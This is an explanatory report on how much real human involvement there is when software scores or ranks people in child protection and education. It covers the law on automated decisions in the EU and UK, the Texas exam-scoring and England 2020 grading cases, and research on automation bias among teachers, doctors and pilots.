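The gap is 2 percentage points in the first case (98% − 96%) and 60 in the second (90% − 30%). With only 50 reports in each group, chance could easily produce a 2-point gap but is very unlikely to produce a 60-point one. Whoever sorts the accounts into serious and benign should not know the scores or the decisions, because knowing that a colleague investigated a report could make it seem more serious.

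A small gap could also mean that the workers investigate nearly everything. The council can check this by repeating the exercise with 100 reports that received a low score. The table gives invented results for three offices, as the number of reports investigated out of 50.

| Office | High score, serious account | High score, benign account | Low score, serious account | Low score, benign account |
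|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score decides | 49 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| The workers decide | 45 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Nearly every report leads to an investigation | 49 | 48 | 48 | 46 |

In the office where the workers decide, a high score still leads them to investigate a few more reports of both kinds, as one would expect if they use it as one input among others.

The test identifies who decides, not whether the decisions are good. Among the high-scoring reports, the workers who decided for themselves left five serious accounts uninvestigated, while those who followed the score left one but investigated 33 more benign accounts. Suppose, crudely, that every serious account concerns a child in danger and every benign one a safe family. If a missed child is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, following the score does slightly better (a total harm of 57 against 60). If a missed child is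 only four times as bad, the workers who decided for themselves do much better (35 against 52). A large gap could also come from prejudice, for example if workers took some callers less seriously because of their accents, so the council has to choose a difference between cases that ought to matter.

The main objection to the test is that uniform decisions may be right. If the score contains everything relevant, workers who treat equal scores differently are only adding noise, and research on formulas and clinicians gives some reason to expect this. Uniformity can be right even if the score leaves something out. If a high score means a 60% risk and a benign account divides the odds of danger by three, the risk falls to 33%. An agency that investigates whenever the risk is above 10% should still investigate. Careful workers would therefore investigate high-scoring cases with and without such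 an account, and would appear to be following the score blindly.

The practical solution is to run the test on scores near the point where the agency would act. When a score means a 15% risk, the same benign account lowers the risk to about 6%, and careful workers would stop investigating most of those reports. If they keep investigating them anyway, the score is probably determining their decisions.

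If the score captures everything that matters, the objection succeeds and delegation is a reasonable policy. Some agencies adopt it openly by requiring an investigation above a set score. The council should still tell families that it is delegation. The case for it rests on the score's accuracy and on the people who chose the threshold, and a worker's signature does not strengthen it. In the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court likewise considered how heavily a lender relied on a credit score, not just who formally made the decision.

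In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) define delegation by results. They divide the AI's performance alone by the joint performance of person and AI, and treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. They have tried this only in a computer simulation. A worker who ignored the software, studied every file and happened to be equally accurate would also have a ratio of 1, so accuracy alone can't establish who decided. Their framework does include a useful check on skill, which is to test people periodically with the AI switched off.

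### Ranked lists and pre-filled answers

A school counsellor has time to see 20 of the 300 pupils in a year group this term. Software ranks all 300 by predicted risk of dropping out, and she works down the list. She talks to each pupil at length, ignores the score once the conversation starts, and often concludes that nothing is wrong. She makes her own decisions about those 20 pupils. But if 18 of the 300 pupils need help and 12 of them are in the top 20, she makes no decision about the other 6.

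The list decides that pupils below the cut-off will not see the counsellor, and nobody signs off on that decision. It still looks like decision support because it makes no recommendation about anyone. The school can apply the same-score test by comparing low-scoring pupils whose teachers are worried about them with low-scoring pupils whose teachers are not. If neither group ever reaches the counsellor, the list is deciding who gets noticed. The school can change that by reserving some of the 20 places for pupils whom teachers refer, and perhaps one or two for pupils drawn at random from the rest of the list.

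When a system pre-fills an answer, a person still sees every case, but agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. If marking software has already entered 14, a history teacher can accept it with one click, but to change it to 12 she has to read the essay closely enough to justify the change. Some systems submit the mark at a deadline unless somebody changes it, so the teacher can veto a mark but her approval is no longer required. The school can measure how much the pre-filled mark influences teachers by giving different teachers the same old essays with different marks filled in. If teachers who saw a 14 give an essay 14 and those who saw an 11 give it 11, the software is determining the mark.

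One possible remedy is to hide the software's answer until the teacher has given her own. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, tested a version of this in 2026 with 59 trainee teachers. Each predicted the final grades of 25 pupils from eight facts, including their earlier grades. Half saw the AI's prediction before deciding, while the others decided first and could revise their answer after seeing it. The two groups' errors did not differ significantly, and those who decided first were less confident.

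The experiment was small, and it tested predicting a grade from a table of facts, which is a different task from marking an essay. It gives a school little reason to expect more accurate marks if teachers go first. But going first does leave a record of what the teacher thought before she saw the software's answer, and a school needs that record to tell whether she agreed with the software or copied it.

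### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then used a statistical model, much simpler than today's AI, to keep results in line with earlier years. For larger groups, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its current pupils' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In very small groups, pupils received the grades their teachers had submitted.

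The process could have been mistaken for decision support because teachers had contributed a judgement about every pupil, but the model used only part of what they supplied. A teacher could raise a girl's grade by moving her from fourth to first in the ranking, but if nobody at her school had recently done better than a B, even excellent reasons for thinking she deserved an A* could hardly affect the result. On results day in August, nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the ones schools had submitted.

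Ministers and officials arguably kept human control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. The model was designed to keep grades comparable from year to year, an aim that ministers and Ofqual had chosen. Officials understood how it worked and knew that they would have to answer for it, and Ofqual's chief regulator resigned before the end of the month. But many pupils still received a grade that no one had judged to be right for them.

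After four days of protest, the government let pupils keep the higher of the school's grade and the model's. This largely returned the decision to teachers, and the share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths. As Ofqual had expected, unadjusted teacher grades were generous. Its model had corrected for this nationally by overriding teachers' judgements about individual pupils.

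### Automated test scoring in Texas

Texas routinely uses software to score answers in its state STAAR tests, which pupils take from about the age of eight. The results affect whether pupils pass courses and how the state grades their schools. A 2023 redesign multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven, and the state turned to a scoring engine to keep up. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the engine was trained on 3,000 answers that people had already scored twice.

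Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated scoring engine first scores every written answer in English. At least 25% of answers then go to trained human scorers, as do answers that are unusual or on which the engine has low confidence. When a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. People score all the Spanish tests. The Austin Chronicle and Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) both report that this was still the practice in 2026.

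For roughly three quarters of answers, then, no person reads the work before the score counts. This is delegation with people on the loop, who compare the engine's scores with human ones throughout the scoring period. The agency told the Chronicle that it pauses the process and rescores answers if the two diverge too far. The remaining quarter get a human decision, and a fuller one than the history teacher's click, provided that the scorers don't see the engine's score first. The engine's confidence helps to determine which pupils get a human reader. If it gives an essay the wrong score with high confidence, a person will notice only if the essay is in the sample or somebody asks for a rescore.

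Rescores have added to distrust of the system. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the city's school district asked people to rescore 5,420 tests and 35% of the scores rose. Across Texas, scores changed on 28% of about 21,600 rescored tests. These figures don't establish that the engine marks harshly, because districts choose the tests they think were scored too low, the rules don't allow a score to fall, and people gave some of the original scores. A Texas court pointed out in July 2025 that a rescore can show that the engine and a person disagree without showing which was right.

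The results for the youngest pupils are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, 85% received higher scores, and in nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. A fair comparison would have people rescore a random sample of tests without seeing the first score, and let scores fall as well as rise.

In September 2026, Texas Public Radio reported that a human review had raised the scores of about 27,200 pupils. The engine had scored none of the answers involved, so the episode is not evidence against it. The answers were words, numbers or short phrases that had been marked wrong under fixed rules. The agency gave the example of a pupil who wrote "ferst" for "first". The expert reviewers did what tracking requires by recognising answers that deserved credit but that the rules did not allow for.

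Texas has since changed who gets a second reading. Districts that request one pay $50 if the score doesn't improve, so a pupil's chances of getting one have depended partly on whether the district would risk the fee. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has rescored essays in the reading and writing tests without waiting for a request when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level. People do this by hand, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. House Bill 8 (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires automatic rescoring for the tests that will replace STAAR from the 2027–28 school year, but the subsection that creates this duty doesn't require a person to do it.

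The change puts human readers where a single point matters most, but it does less for pupils whose essays are most seriously misscored. A third-grader whose essay deserves four more points than it received may have scored well below the next level. A human will then read the essay only if it falls in the sample, the engine flags it, or the district pays to request a human reading.

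## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

The same-score test measures whether a worker or a score determines the decision. Data protection law in the EU and the UK draws a similar distinction, giving people special protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

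### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data across the EU since May 2018. Article 22, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, the article applies only when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has serious enough effects.

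Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having somebody click "approve", even though a literal reading would allow it. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automatically generated profile, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement.

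The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the same position a year later. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law might treat their decisions as solely automated. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system. A careful worker with a good tool will also agree with it most of the time, so the risk to an organisation comes from having no evidence that the worker assessed the case.

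A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, as refusing a state benefit does. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. Under the 2018 guidelines, it depends on how far a decision affects a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Their examples include access to education, such as university admission. Refusing a child a school place would therefore probably qualify, while an AI tutor's choice of the next exercise would not. Many of the decisions schools make about pupils are less clear than either of these cases.

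Even a decision that meets all three conditions can be lawful. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Each requires safeguards for the person affected. Only the last is likely to be much use to a school or child protection agency, because parents can't easily consent freely to an agency that can take them to court, and a young child has no contract with their school.

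Article 22 does not mention children, but Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the regulation's articles, says that solely automated decisions "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create a prohibition alone, so the 2018 guidelines did not impose an absolute ban. They advised organisations not to rely on Article 22's exceptions to make solely automated decisions about children unless necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare. That qualification could cover a lot in child protection, where an agency could say that everything it does with a risk score is meant to protect a child's welfare.

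### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and erase some of it. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

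The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the South African law firm Michalsons. *SCHUFA case*, by the British law firm TLT, sets out the reasoning. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and readily found that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

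Whether a score is a decision remains open to argument, and Verfassungsblog found this the least clear part of the judgment. The court accepted the German court's description of how much banks rely on SCHUFA without investigating it. It then sent the case back for the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. But according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judgment did settle that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

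The judgment matters for councils that buy risk scores. Of the three invented offices in the same-score test, the one where the score decided investigated 97 of its 100 high-scoring reports, and the one where workers decided investigated 60. The office where the score decided looks much like the bank, even though a social worker signed every file. But "in almost all cases" is a poor measure of reliance by itself. The third office also investigated 97 of its high-scoring reports, but it investigated 94 of its low-scoring ones too, so the score had hardly any influence there. To show that an agency draws strongly on a score, a family would also need to know what happened to people with low scores, and only the agency has those figures.

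### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. Its courts may take later CJEU judgments such as SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow them. Parliament replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

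The ICO's *What is ADM?* lists three questions an organisation now has to answer: whether the system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement". That last phrase is now in the legislation, but previously it was only the regulators' interpretation of "solely". Under Article 22A, anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person. Producing a risk score for a child is profiling, so the more a decision depends on the score, the harder it is to call the human involvement meaningful.

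If the answer to all three questions is yes, the organisation may usually go ahead, provided it meets the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation that relies on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a legal or contractual basis. None of the four articles has a separate rule for children. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful, so the definition could change without another Act.

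The ICO's interpretation is not yet final. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI. The draft shows how the regulator reads the law, but it does not bind the courts.

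Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports that the draft requires human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic and reviewers to be trained. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which covers employers' use of AI in hiring, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

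This is a narrower idea of human control than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. On their account, a council keeps control of software that applies the councillors' own rule about burns on small children. Under the draft guidance, the same software would make solely automated decisions, because nobody takes part in the individual case. A human on the loop, who can step in only after a decision has taken effect, would not count as meaningful involvement either, although she might provide the intervention that Article 22C requires.

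Whether a decision counts as automated can depend on the stage at which people were involved, as England's 2020 exam grades show. Ofqual maintained at the time that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had helped produce the grades. No court ruled on this before the government abandoned the model's grades. Ofqual's argument would probably be weaker under the 2026 draft, because nobody had to review the grade the model produced for each pupil.

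Organisations also have a reason to describe their systems in a way that avoids the rules. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that these systems retain some human involvement. That inference relies heavily on organisations' own accounts. In a survey cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they checked them significantly, but nobody tested what the checks achieved.

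A rule that applies to central government departments, but not to councils, partly avoids this problem. Since 2024, departments have had to publish details of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Adding a reviewer does not remove this duty, because the duty depends on the tool's influence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it in a given case, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

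They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It gives particular attention to systems that provide information or recommendations for people to act on. Legislation rarely names a psychological weakness in the people it appoints as a safeguard. The remedy is modest, though, because a supplier could arguably comply with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it.

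Article 26 requires a school or other organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to what a busy teacher needs than anything in Article 14. But both articles mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. They don't require a reviewer to examine every case, and they set no minimum review time or correction rate.

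An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Four of them are in education:

- deciding who gets into an educational institution, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning;
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access;
- monitoring pupils for prohibited behaviour during tests.

Marking software therefore falls within the list, and so may an AI tutor that assesses pupils' answers to choose their next lesson. A supplier can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. It is less clear whether the list includes child protection tools. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility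 for essential benefits and services, but a score that ranks reports for investigation does not clearly decide eligibility for either.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. Systems already on the market by that date will mostly be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline even without such changes. The Act's ban on using AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025, and adding a human reviewer does not make that use lawful.

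### Tasks reserved for people

Some rules avoid having to define meaningful involvement by reserving a task for people. The clearest example in education is Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker. In September 2023, the regulator wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set exams and issue qualifications, to confirm that such marking would break its rules (Ofqual, 2024). The ban follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, quotes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway applies the rule to its own marking and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves for its qualifications.

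Ofqual described its stance as precautionary. Besides the requirement for human judgement, it cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. In a January 2026 blog post, it added that candidates must be able to challenge a mark. A reviewer who hears an appeal needs to know why an answer received 14 marks, and a language model's explanation may not be the real reason for the mark. Ofqual told awarding organisations in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was also unlikely to comply.

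The ban does not cover all marking by computer. Ofqual does not count a computer as AI if it marks answers against a fixed scheme set by experts, because it can't adapt beyond the scheme. On this account, a multiple-choice paper needs no human marker. It is also unclear how much a person must do when AI is involved. The 2024 policy rules out AI as a "sole" marker, but Williamson writes at one point that using it as a "sole or primary" marker would not comply. If software marked every script and examiners re-marked one in ten, the process would appear to break either version, because software would be the only marker of the other nine. The difference would matter if examiners instead glanced at every script, because the software might then no longer be the sole marker but would surely still be the primary one.

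Ofqual replaced the policy paper on 16 July 2026, but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reprinted the announcement in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The announcement puts more emphasis on safe innovation and growth, but does not suggest that the human marker has become optional.

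Several American states have reserved some professional roles for people. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, passed in 2025 and effective that July, bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. The law is aimed at replacement, such as a chatbot doing the counsellor's job. It probably doesn't stop a counsellor from using software to choose which 20 of 300 pupils to see, because she still does the counselling herself.

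Illinois's law on therapy, passed in August 2025, goes into more detail. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. Therapists can use it for administrative work, but they need the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The law does not specify how much of the client's case the professional must consider before approving it.

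The other Illinois law concerns community colleges, which offer two-year courses after secondary school. Since 1 January 2026, it has required a qualified person to teach each course and barred colleges from using an AI program in place of that person as the sole source of instruction. Instructors may use AI to augment their teaching. As with Ofqual's rule, much depends on the word "sole". A college could comply by having an instructor set up the software in September and answer occasional questions, though students might reasonably feel that the software was teaching them.

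### A pupil placed in a lower set

Suppose a secondary school in England uses software to sort 180 new pupils into five maths sets. The software predicts each pupil's attainment from earlier test results, attendance and homework, and recommends the fourth set for an 11-year-old girl. The head of maths goes through the list in 20 minutes, less than seven seconds per pupil. She changes three placements and approves the rest, including the girl's. The fourth set will take the foundation tier of the maths GCSE, the exam that pupils sit at 16. The highest possible grade in that tier is a 5, on a scale that runs to 9.

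If this happened in an EU country, the girl's parents could make a good case that the software decided her placement. Its recommendations stood for 177 of 180 pupils (98%), which is close to "almost all cases". The school might reply that SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, while it ran its own software and could answer the parents' questions itself. The school would then have to show that the head of maths had some actual influence on the girl's placement. The head's three changes show that she could influence the list, but not that she considered this pupil.

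The parents would have more trouble with the third condition, that the decision has a significant effect. Schools can move pupils between sets, and a maths set matters much less than a university place. But few decisions about an 11-year-old have consequences that last five years, and this one may cap her grade. If a court found the effect too small, Article 22 would give the girl no protection, however little attention anyone had paid to her. If the court found it significant and the decision solely automated, the school would need an exception, most likely a national law authorising the practice.

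In England the same two uncertainties give the school an incentive to argue that seven seconds is enough. If the decision was significant and the head's involvement was not meaningful, the school could still use the software, but it would have to tell the parents about the decision and let them put their side, reach a person and contest the placement. If her involvement was meaningful, those four duties would not apply. A family can therefore end up with fewer rights when a hasty review just passes the test than when a school openly automates the decision and hears complaints properly.

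Some duties apply either way. The school must still process the girl's data fairly and answer a request from her parents to see it. It may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, written for the older rules, explains that one trigger is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people "based on automated processing". The processing need not be the sole basis. An assessment might persuade the school to give the head of maths more time, but it does not entitle the girl to a review of the decision.

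Once the AI Act's duties start, software like this will almost certainly count as high-risk in the EU, because it assesses the level of education a pupil will receive. Since it also profiles pupils, the supplier could not use the exemption. The school would have to put a competent, trained person in charge of the software and tell families it was in use. If the placement significantly affected the girl and she thought it harmed her fundamental rights, she could ask for an explanation of the software's role. Yet the head of maths might satisfy Article 14 without doing anything differently. She knew how the software worked and was free to overrule it, and her three changes would look like evidence of effective oversight.

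Ofqual's rule would protect the girl only when she sat the exam. A trained examiner would have to judge her paper, but software could have placed her, at 11, in a set that ruled out grades 6 to 9. The rule would not cover that decision because an internal set placement is not marking and no awarding organisation was involved. American pupils have no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and the state laws that reserve certain roles for people would not cover set placement. In Nevada, the school could not let a chatbot take over the counsellor's role if the girl became distressed about her set, but the law would not require a person to decide which set she joined.

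## Why people miss the errors they are asked to catch

Rules on human involvement rely on reviewers noticing when software is wrong. The head of maths who went through 180 set placements in 20 minutes had little chance of spotting mistakes. A slower review would help, but research on pilots, doctors and teachers suggests that people still fail to correct many automated mistakes when they have enough time, and even when they have the right answer in front of them.

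### Two faults and two kinds of error

Psychologists distinguish two faults in how people use automated systems. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than it deserves. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it usually works. A history teacher shows automation bias if she reads an essay closely, thinks it deserves a 17, and lowers her mark to 15 only because the software gave it a 14. She shows complacency if she stops reading the essays after the software gives twenty sensible marks in a row. Making her spend five minutes on each essay might prevent the complacency, but it would do little about the bias.

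The mistakes that follow also take two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a teacher approves a 14 that should have been a 17. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. If no alert arrives about a boy who has stopped eating lunch, for example, a safeguarding lead may overlook him, and reviewing the alerts she does receive can't prevent that.

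Bias and complacency can each produce either error. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that the two faults overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

Research on the problem began in the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. In 1993, Parasuraman and two colleagues had students steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The students caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Students whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

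Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared the two kinds of error in another flight simulation in 1999. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. When the aid's advice contradicted accurate gauges, most students followed the aid.

Professionals make both errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on doctors. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Sánchez also cites a study of errors of omission among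 ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI.

Both studies included far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that these errors can mislead doctors, but not how often patients are harmed as a result. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and false alarms were no more common. People who are poor at catching an AI's mistakes can still do better with it than without it if it is right often enough.

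### Why the errors get through

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number we have already seen and adjust it too little. A teacher who asks whether an essay is worth 14 will probably look for features that fit a 14, which most essays have.

Effort also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American adults to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Pre-filled marks also take more effort to change than to accept.

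Rare errors make checking feel pointless. Suppose that marking software gets 2 essays in 100 badly wrong. A pile of 30 then has about a 55% chance of containing no bad marks (0.98³⁰). If a proper check takes five minutes, the teacher spends on average just over four hours for each bad mark she finds, even if she never misses one. Reading less closely is a fairly reasonable response, given everything else her pupils need from her. More accurate software makes errors rarer still, so it can lead teachers to check less carefully.

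A good record builds trust that may outlast the good performance. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A user's own experience is also an unreliable guide to how well a system works. Sánchez describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them was well placed to notice these error rates. A teacher who sees thirty essays a week from one class has much the same problem.

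### A wrong mark under two labels

The most direct test of teachers comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 practising teachers a piece of student work with an obviously wrong mark and varied who had supposedly awarded it.

Each teacher saw one exercise from their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. It had five answers, and a checklist stated whether each was right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark at two points per answer. The mark already on the work was always 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers also decided at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system. The teacher then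 entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

The gap was 3 for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged and 0 for one who gave the fair mark.

| Mark of 5/10 | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

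For harsh marks, the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as the teachers' subject, county, age, education and usual leniency, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The researchers emphasise this adjusted difference, which is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference (−0.11 points, interval −0.63 to 0.41), but the interval is so wide that it does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

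The label mattered less than the wrong mark itself. Teachers had the correct mark in the checklist, yet their marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them 3 points away. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring. No group marked the work without first seeing a 5, so some of the gap may have another cause. A few teachers may have given credit for effort or thought the five answers deserved unequal weight.

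Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology showed the extra deference to harsh AI marks. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. A school might well choose people from the first set of groups to review AI marks. However, the differences between the groups are uncertain, and for some, including age, the confidence intervals overlap.

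Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted the AI more because its harshness made it seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because they asked about the grader's ability only after teachers had entered a mark, and in both versions teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. When asked later, the same teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5), so disliking AI marking evidently did not stop people from deferring to it.

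The experiment has limits. It was a survey of about seven minutes with one exercise per teacher, and no pupil's grade depended on the answer. No AI had marked anything, so the results show how teachers react to the label, not to a real product they are familiar with. Real essays come without a checklist, which makes errors harder to see. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure might make teachers rely more on AI or more on their own judgement. Because every mark they showed was wrong, they could not find out how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one.

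Two larger trials should help. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a planned trial in which 1,500 teachers would be given no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the marks would be right and some wrong, to test whether teachers can tell the difference. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a plan for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work, a third of them with an ordinary chatbot and a third with one trained to be either fair or harsh. The work would also carry different pupils' names, to test for prejudice. Data collection was due to finish by July 2026, but neither team appears to have published results.

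### Experts who reject good advice

Reviewers can also make a good system worse by overruling it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by crediting the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise without help and 20 in each of four versions of the task with AI advice. The AI judged 16 of every 20 correctly.

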